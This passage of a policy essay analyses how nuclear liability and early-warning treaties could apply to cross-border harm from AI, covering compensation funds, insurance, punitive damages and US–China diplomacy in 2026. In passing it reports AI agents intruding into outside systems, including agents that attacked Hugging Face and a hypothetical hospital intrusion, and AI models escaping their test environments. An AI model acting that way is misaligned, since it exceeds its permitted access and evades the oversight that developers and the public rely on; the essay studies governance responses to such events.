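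Holding the publisher liable is much less defensible for open-weight models, which anyone may download. The publisher cannot recall a copy or stop someone from removing its safeguards. Unlimited liability for every later use would probably stop any company with money to lose from releasing these models. But exempting publishers entirely would leave some victims with nobody to sue.

Motor insurance offers a partial answer. Each EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A treaty could create a similar fund for harm that untraced users cause with AI models, and companies that publish powerful open weights could pay into it according to how widely people use their models. A criminal who downloaded a model and used it to cause harm would still be liable, but is unlikely to be both caught and able to pay.

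### Which event, and what proof?

The nuclear conventions cover damage from radioactive material at a known installation or on its way to one. AI has no such physical boundary. Trout suggests governments could define a Critical AI Occurrence by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and facilities affected.

American nuclear law shows the danger of setting the threshold too high. Power companies give up most of their defences only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator decided that even the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify. Victims of an AI accident might likewise wait months to learn whether their combined losses had reached the treaty's threshold, and therefore whether they had to prove fault.

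A trigger based on observable events, like those suggested for the duty to warn, would avoid this. The hospital would know on the first day that strict liability applied. A minor intrusion would also qualify, but the claim would be small. The treaty could keep a financial threshold for its international fund, which need not pay until the developer's money has run out.

Victims would still have to prove that the AI caused their harm. The Lisbon hospital could match its own records against the developer's to show that the agent had been in its system. Proving that a model had contributed to a biological attack would be much harder if several people had asked it questions, obtained materials elsewhere and done the laboratory work themselves. The blogger aashishreddy contrasts this with the clear chain from a reactor failure to the harm it causes, and suggests transparency rules and presumptions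 written into the law.

Such a presumption might require developers to keep records of what their agents did on outside networks. If the hospital showed that a developer's agent had been in its system shortly before the failure, the court would presume that the agent had caused it, and the developer could use its records to prove otherwise. A developer that had kept no records would lose. The biological case would still be difficult, because a record of a conversation cannot show whether the attackers could have carried out the attack without the AI's answer.

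Kierans and colleagues want developers to record not only their agents' actions but also the risks the company noticed, the trade-offs it accepted and its reasons. They also suggest certification by a federal body in the United States. They argue that such a standard would already matter under American negligence law, since courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a reasonable company does. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer that ignored published guidance on AI risk might similarly be found negligent.

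The obvious weakness is that the company writes the documents. Lawyers may advise engineers not to record worries that a court could later read, and a thick file of completed forms can make a careless company look diligent. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before the Fukushima accident. Good records would help the hospital prove its case, but the developer might still lack the money to pay.

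### Does a company this large need a cap?

Governments capped nuclear liability to protect a new industry from ruin. Some AI developers could pay for an ordinary accident without being ruined. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024. A cap of €700 million, the revised Paris Convention's minimum for nuclear operators, would equal about three days of that profit.

Trout has a much higher limit in mind. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so victims would be better off than they are now with compulsory insurance and a cap well above the company's likely assets. He also thinks raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Victims would lose little under a cap that high, because few developers could pay more anyway. But once a treaty contains a cap, companies have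 a reason to lobby for a lower one.

His other reason for a cap is that premiums would be prohibitive without one. But a treaty could limit the required insurance without limiting liability, as Germany does for nuclear operators. Every developer would have to insure a fixed sum and would still be liable for all damage above it.

If there were no limited sum to divide among victims, the treaty could also drop the nuclear rule that sends them all to a single foreign court. The Lisbon hospital could then sue in Portugal, and the treaty could require California to enforce the judgment. Courts in different countries would need to coordinate only if the developer became insolvent or the victims claimed from a shared fund.

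### What insurers offer and exclude

Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI, mostly for losses that are easy to measure. Tran mentions policies from Lloyd's of London insurers that cover the financial cost of errors by AI systems, such as false statements by a chatbot. Other insurers are withdrawing. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

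A victim's own insurance may not help either. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. A hospital might have to argue with its insurer over whether an unidentified intruder was a runaway AI agent or a foreign intelligence service.

aashishreddy explains why nuclear insurance may be a poor guide. Reactor designs changed slowly, physics limited the ways they could fail, and earlier incidents gave insurers data. Frontier models change every few months, and no one has a record of catastrophic failures from which to calculate a premium. This is the strongest objection to Trout, though he anticipates it by expecting insurers to study how such accidents could happen instead of relying on past claims.

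The history of nuclear insurance supports both of them in part. Insurers in the 1950s had no past claims to go on either, but they still covered the first plants. The shortage of data didn't prevent insurance, but such shortages do keep the sums low. Cover of around $200 billion would be 400 times what American insurers now provide for harm to a nuclear plant's neighbours. A realistic first requirement for an AI developer might be in the hundreds of millions. That would be enough to compensate the Lisbon hospital, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, although a company with billions at stake might not change much to save on the premium.

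### Making rivals or governments pay the rest

Compensation above the insured sum has to come from the developer, its competitors or the public. Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that if a frontier AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, all the other frontier companies would have to cover the excess. He takes the idea from American state associations in which insurance companies pay the policyholders of a failed rival, and it also resembles the levy on nuclear reactor owners.

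Each company's share would depend on its risk. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on, for example, computing power and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurance agency sets charges for banks. Because companies would have to pay for one another's disasters, he expects them to watch each other and share safety techniques. They could set up mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done.

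Setting each company's share is difficult because computing power and revenue measure its size, not how careful it is, so a cautious large developer would pay more than a reckless small one. The regulator could adjust the shares with test results, but testers do not yet agree on how to evaluate agents. Close monitoring between competitors could turn into an agreement on prices or release dates, which competition law forbids. A national scheme would not bind foreign rivals, so American companies would pay for each other while Chinese ones contributed nothing.

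Tran considers compensating victims with public money, as in the upper layers of the nuclear system. She also considers the no-fault scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for rare injuries from Covid-19 vaccines in poorer countries, which let people claim without suing a manufacturer. Such a scheme would suit victims in countries with slow courts and few insurers. But the public had asked for the vaccines, whereas private companies build most AI for profit, and Tran warns of "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". She also points out that high compulsory sums could exclude poorer countries from a treaty. She deliberately does not recommend a design, so she leaves open who would pay and how much, the questions governments would find hardest to agree on.

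### Illustration: a loss of €40 billion in three countries

Suppose an AI agent built by a French developer spreads through payment systems and hospitals, and victims can prove losses of €10 billion in France, €22 billion in Germany and €8 billion in Greece (all invented figures).

Suppose next that the revised Paris and Brussels rules applied to AI, with the same amounts. The developer pays the first €700 million, which covers 1.75 per cent of every claim. French victims receive €175 million, German victims €385 million and Greek victims €140 million. France and the other Brussels members provide the next €800 million. Greece has not joined the Brussels convention, so this money is divided between French victims (€250 million) and German victims (€550 million) in proportion to their losses.

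If a fund replaced the €800 million, each member state could pay in €200,000 for every megawatt of electricity that its AI data centres can use. Power is a crude measure of computing capacity, but outsiders can check it more easily than a count of chips. If the members together had 50,000 megawatts, the fund would hold €10 billion. France would pay €400 million for an assumed 2,000 megawatts, Germany €500 million for 2,500, and Greece €20 million for 100. The other members would provide more than nine-tenths of the money.

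The table's last column assumes that the countries with most of the world's data centres stay out, leaving the members with only 8,000 megawatts and the fund with only €1.6 billion. Each total includes the developer's €700 million.

| Victims in | Loss | Paris and Brussels layers | Fund with 50,000 megawatts | Fund with 8,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €10 billion | €425 million (4.3%) | €2.68 billion (27%) | €575 million (5.8%) |
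| Germany | €22 billion | €935 million (4.3%) | €5.89 billion (27%) | €1.27 billion (5.8%) |
| Greece | €8 billion | €140 million (1.8%) | €2.14 billion (27%) | €460 million (5.8%) |
| All three | €40 billion | €1.5 billion (3.8%) | €10.7 billion (27%) | €2.3 billion (5.8%) |

Under the nuclear amounts, more than 95% of victims' losses go uncompensated. The large fund pays seven times as much, and pays Greek victims on the same terms as the others, but it still leaves €29.3 billion unpaid. The fund would pay nothing to people in countries outside the treaty or to businesses whose losses the court found too remote, such as a wholesaler whose customers could not pay for a week.

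The contribution rate matters as much as the membership. The worldwide nuclear fund charges SDR 300 per megawatt of reactor heat, a rate that would raise only about €18 million from 50,000 megawatts of data centres. An AI data centre costs tens of millions of euros per megawatt to build and equip, so a charge of €200,000 per megawatt would be no more than about 1 per cent of that. Paying every claim in full would take roughly €790,000 per megawatt, which is still a small part of what the owners would already have spent. The industry could therefore afford to cover a loss of €40 billion if governments agreed to require it.

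Removing the cap on the developer's liability could help victims more than the fund does. If the French company had €15 billion left after its insurance had paid, and victims could legally claim all of it, they would recover €25.7 billion in total with the large fund, or 64 per cent of their losses. If the developer were a small company with few assets, removing the cap would add almost nothing, and victims would depend almost entirely on the fund.

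Charging by computing capacity would also assign some of the cost to the wrong state. A Gulf state that hosted data centres for an American developer would pay for that capacity, even if the engineers who made the mistake worked in California. The treaty could split each contribution between the state hosting the data centre and the state where the developer has its headquarters, but this would complicate the accounts.

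### Losses that no fund can repay

A fund designed for a €40 billion disaster would be almost useless after a much larger one. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion (about €14 trillion), and warns that an AI system might help someone spread a worse virus. The €10 billion fund would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the pandemic's estimated cost. To raise the full amount, members would have to pay about €280 million per megawatt, several times what the data centres cost.

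Trout proposes that governments insure losses that private companies cannot. A government can borrow far more than an insurer, but a disaster on that scale would damage its economy and those of the other contributing countries at the same time. Money cannot bring back the dead, and after a catastrophe that destroyed most of a society, there might be no court to hear a claim and little left to buy with the compensation.

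Liability gives developers too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed their assets. A company with €100 billion would be ruined by a loss of either €200 billion or €14 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is the same in both cases. To address this, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, when an accident small enough to compensate shows that the developer had also been running a risk too large to insure. Trout names Weil as the exception in a literature that had largely ignored catastrophic losses.

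Suppose a company releases a model that has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a €10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a €10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is €10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = €1 billion. The company could never pay for the disaster, so the court charges it for that risk when the small accident happens. Because the small accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be €10 billion for the company to face the full expected cost in advance.

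The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were 1 in a million, the right award would be €100 million instead of €10 billion, and each side could find experts to support its figure. The award in the example is a thousand times the victim's loss. The United States Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of ten or more times the loss will rarely be constitutional, and courts in Germany and Japan refuse to enforce punitive awards from abroad. A treaty could avoid some of these objections by making the developer pay a penalty into the compensation fund instead, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

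Weil's method also needs a smaller accident to come first, so that a court can award damages for the risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is the first serious failure, only a regulator with the power to stop the release could have prevented it.

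## Would the states that host frontier developers join?

A treaty on cross-border AI harm would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, and nobody can make either government join. Their decisions on the nuclear treaties give some idea of what might persuade them. Both accepted the duty to warn and the peer reviews. The United States ratified the compensation fund treaty more than ten years after signing it, and China has joined no nuclear liability treaty.

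### One month or eighteen years

| Treaty | From adoption to entry into force | Ratifications needed | Main cost to a party | What a non-party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 1 month | 3 states | Less secrecy after an accident | The same warning, if the release may reach it |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 2 years 4 months | 22 states, 17 of them with reactors | Officials' time and some embarrassment | Perhaps safer reactors next door |
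| Supplementary Compensation Convention | 17 years 7 months | 5 states with 400,000 megawatts of reactor heat | Public money, and its citizens' right to sue at home | Nothing from the fund |
| Revised Paris and Brussels conventions | Almost 18 years | Two-thirds of the Paris members, all the Brussels members | More insurance and larger state guarantees | Part of the operator's payment, in some cases |

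These dates exaggerate the difference, because the notification treaty needed only three states to take effect. The Soviet Union ratified it in December 1986, the United States in September 1988 and Britain in 1990. The 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention also needed only five states and took effect after six years, yet it still has only 17 members. Membership is the better measure, and the gap there is still wide, with 136 parties to the notification treaty and twelve to the compensation fund.

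The treaties' different demands explain most of this. A government that joins the Early Notification Convention has to name a contact point and report accidents it probably couldn't keep secret anyway. The liability treaties required finance ministries to guarantee money, power companies to buy more insurance and parliaments to rewrite the law on damages. Insurers hesitated over the new environmental claims and the thirty-year period for injury claims in the revised Paris Convention. The European Union's members had also agreed to ratify together, so the slowest of them delayed the rest.

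States joined the notification treaty even though the IAEA passes warnings to affected countries whether or not they are members. In theory, states should neglect a treaty whose benefits they can get without joining, but joining this one required so little that few governments had a reason to stay out. The compensation fund does exclude non-members, but a share of a small fund after an unlikely accident is not worth much to most countries, and the states that did join did so mainly for other reasons.

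### Why Moscow agreed to give warnings

G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, called for a reporting convention on 5 May 1986, nine days after the Chernobyl explosion. In a televised speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also proposed an international system of prompt warning. Government experts drafted the convention in less than four weeks that summer. They could work quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985.

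By then Moscow had little left to lose by joining, because its silence had failed to hide the accident and had made foreigners doubt whatever it said next. The treaty also left out the terms Moscow had most reason to fear. It did not mention compensation for Chernobyl, did not cover nuclear weapons, and let a state refuse to go to court. By joining, the Soviet Union could present itself as a responsible nuclear power and keep building reactors.

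In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich describes a similar mixture of motives at the IAEA's foundation. She writes that President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the agency was also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new order. She argues that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were the ones states were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones available. The same is true of the 1986 convention, which has a vague trigger and no penalties.

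### Why exporters wanted the compensation fund

Chernobyl made American reactor makers more worried that if a reactor they had supplied abroad failed, the victims might sue them, either locally or in the United States. The Supplementary Compensation Convention requires such claims to be heard in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and it shields suppliers from liability. For a manufacturer, this protection is worth far more than the convention's compensation fund.

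The treaty was also cheap for the American government. With a fund of SDR 165 million, as in the earlier example, the United States would pay at most 30 per cent, or about $69 million, after an accident abroad. Under a 2007 law, nuclear suppliers, which gain from the treaty, are to cover this contribution so that taxpayers do not have to. The United States ratified the treaty in 2008.

Japan joined because of Fukushima, though not mainly to compensate foreigners. American companies with experience dismantling reactors wanted protection from lawsuits before working at the ruined plant, and the US government pressed Japan to provide it. Japan's own reactor exporters also stood to gain. Japan ratified in January 2015.

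India wanted to buy reactors, and in 2008 it promised the United States that it would join the fund, as part of the deal that reopened nuclear trade between them. It ratified in February 2016, partly to reassure foreign manufacturers worried by its 2010 law on suppliers' liability, but their doubts remained.

In both cases the commercial pressure came from the exporters. A country that wanted foreign expertise accepted a treaty because the companies selling it, and their government, asked for one. In India, this pressure succeeded without a new disaster.

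### The same calculation for AI

Warnings are again the least burdensome commitment, at least between two countries that both have frontier developers. Suppose, using invented figures, that American AI agents cause ten incidents a year in China and Chinese agents cause ten in the United States. Each warning places a burden of 1 on the sender, in embarrassment and officials' time, and brings the receiver a benefit of 5. Each country then bears a total burden of 10 and receives a total benefit of 50.

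Australia is in a weaker position because it hosts no frontier developer. If American AI agents cause two incidents there, Washington spends 2 on warnings that save Australia 10 and receives none in return. Washington may still agree, since Australia is an ally that can offer intelligence and minerals. But the example suggests why the first channel is only between Washington and Beijing. Nuclear warnings were easier to exchange widely because many countries had reactors and any of them might be downwind of another.

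A government's loss from sending a warning also varies. If the report exposes a secret operation or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, the loss might be much more than 5, and the government would be tempted to say nothing.

Peer review would cost little, and both countries already accept it for reactors. They would probably object that it gives a rival's officials an excuse to ask about unreleased models. The US government also objects in principle to new international bodies.

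Compensation is much harder, because an AI treaty that made developers liable would expose American exporters to claims, whereas the nuclear fund moved liability from American exporters to foreign operators. Washington would more readily accept a treaty that directed claims to the local customer, but then the Lisbon hospital might have a valid claim against a start-up with no money.

The sums would be larger too. At €200,000 per megawatt, the rate used earlier for an imaginary AI fund, a country with 30,000 megawatts of AI data centres would owe €6 billion after a disaster. That is about a hundred times the most the United States would owe in the nuclear example.

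American developers might still come to want a treaty. So far, unlike the reactor makers of the 1950s, they have sold their products worldwide without special protection. If a few European courts awarded very large damages, or insurers stopped covering foreign claims, common rules with predictable limits would look more attractive. China has less reason to expect this pressure, because it has stayed out of the nuclear liability treaties while building one of the world's largest reactor fleets.

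### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Neither government signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026 or the Paris Call of November, but both accepted a bilateral channel for AI incidents. So they are willing to make some agreements, and the terms they accepted are evidence of what else they might join.

The United States objects to new institutions for overseeing AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that, according to a White House official, Washington would urge the G20 group of large economies not to create any. Canada intended to argue for more attention to safety. The United States had already declined to sign a statement at the Paris AI summit in 2025. But Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the talks on the Paris Call, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to the Emirati newspaper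 Al Bayan. None of the four countries was among the six that signed that day.

Six days later the United States signed an AI agreement it had designed itself. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) describes a declaration in which ten countries, including Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agree to protect AI technology and critical infrastructure together. They plan a working group on AI security and resilience, which could one day exchange warnings among members. The United States had no difficulty joining this agreement, which offers members safer supplies and keeps "hostile actors" out.

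China objected to the pact the next day. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be no "exclusive groupings". China has long preferred wider forums, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. President Xi also called for safeguards when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). These general appeals commit China to little, and it has not said which failures by its own companies it would report or to whom.

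At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for cooperation with Trump's rejection of global regulation. But Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails", so he seems to object less to safeguards than to an international authority setting them.

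The channel had hardly advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way for the two countries to notify each other, which is weaker than the channel the White House announced in September. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the test was whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. New American chip restrictions made that harder, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

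On 20 November, Bessent said that rivalry would not affect Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way may accept a duty to warn, which would not reduce its lead, but will reject any rule that slows its own developers more than its rival's.

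Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why slowing AI development is difficult. In this game, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, though he fears that AI is changing too fast for this. Repeated play suits warnings better than a slowdown, because a secret training run might never be discovered. A country that later finds an intruder in its networks can check whether the other side had warned it and, if not, stop sending its own warnings.

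The G20 summit in Miami has not yet taken place. It is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The agenda gives little reason to expect progress, because the United States has cut the G20's working groups to four, one of them on innovation, and wants to discuss how countries can use AI rather than how to restrain it. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, Europeans are likely to defend stricter rules and India to look for a middle way. Trump and Xi also plan to meet there, for the fourth time this year. They could agree on a threshold and a list of contacts without asking the other members for anything.

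### Does agreement need a disaster?

Chernobyl is evidence that an accident that harms other countries can make governments willing to accept binding rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which frightened many people but did no measurable harm abroad, governments were content with voluntary guidelines on warning each other. After Chernobyl, they turned similar ideas into a treaty within five months.

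But disasters do not reliably produce strong treaties. After Fukushima, states refused to make safety reviews compulsory and settled for the Vienna Declaration. States also sometimes agree to treaties without a disaster. Western European governments adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, long before Chernobyl, because manufacturers and insurers wanted rules. In general, the liability rules came from this kind of commercial demand, while the duty to warn was a response to disaster.

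Smaller incidents may be enough for a modest agreement on AI. The United States and China announced their channel less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although neither has named the event that prompted it. Some developers have gone further than the American government by endorsing the Paris Call. Their endorsement shows that they see some advantage in common rules, but not that they would support a treaty that could cost them billions.

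A 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Minval published in Russian translation, is more sceptical. It argues that the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into action. It adds that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

The article mainly criticizes the comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track and account for nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies build AI for profit and move faster than regulators. AI is also useful in almost every industry. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian summary, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* argues that the heads of a few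 companies can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people.

These are serious objections to a treaty that would ration AI chips or send inspectors to count them. They matter less for the accident conventions, which never depended on tracking material across the world. The notification treaty depends on operators telling their governments what has gone wrong, and many operators, including TEPCO, are private companies. But TEPCO needed a licence and had a regulator, while an American AI developer can start a dangerous test without federal approval. Copying also remains a problem, since a downloaded model has no single operator to report an accident.

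The article's history of nuclear weapons is more troubling for an AI treaty than the differences it lists. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which offered security guarantees and access to markets and threatened to withdraw military support. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. On this account, the rules worked largely where a superpower enforced them on a weaker country, but the countries that most need to accept rules on frontier AI are the superpowers themselves.

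LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. They are right about compensation and peer review, because a foreign reviewer can't examine a regulator that doesn't exist. They are only partly right about warnings, because two governments could exchange telephone numbers tomorrow, and a promise to warn might give Congress a reason to require reports from developers. States also don't need to agree on everything at once. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several overlapping institutions with different members, because rivalry and the range of problems made a single global body unlikely. The nuclear treaties developed in a similar way.

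### What importing countries could demand

Countries without frontier developers cannot vote on American or Chinese law, but they can set conditions for selling AI to their hospitals, banks and governments. The international convention on oil pollution damage is a good precedent. It requires member states to make large tankers that use their ports carry insurance, even if the country where the ship is registered has not joined.

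The European Union already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell there. It could add further conditions for the most capable models. A developer would have to:

- warn an affected member state about intrusions by any of its agents, including those in internal tests;
- hold insurance or a bank guarantee that a European court could reach;
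- accept that court's jurisdiction over harm to people in the EU.

The Lisbon hospital could then collect its damages in Europe without asking a Californian judge to enforce the judgment. The rule on internal tests matters most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale anywhere.

A developer might withhold its models if the guarantee were too large, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty over European rules. The American government could also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea have just joined an American pact to secure the supply of chips, so they may not want to risk retaliation. The EU would have to apply the same conditions to its own developers, or the United States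 could fairly call the conditions protectionist.

Even so, such conditions might change what developers ask of the US government. In 1986, American chemical companies supported international limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because they expected domestic limits that would not bind their foreign competitors. An American AI developer that already had to insure itself and report incidents in Europe would have a similar reason to want the same duties for its Chinese rivals. It would have most to gain if those rivals also sold to European customers, whereas a Chinese company that only publishes models for anyone to download has no European sales to lose.
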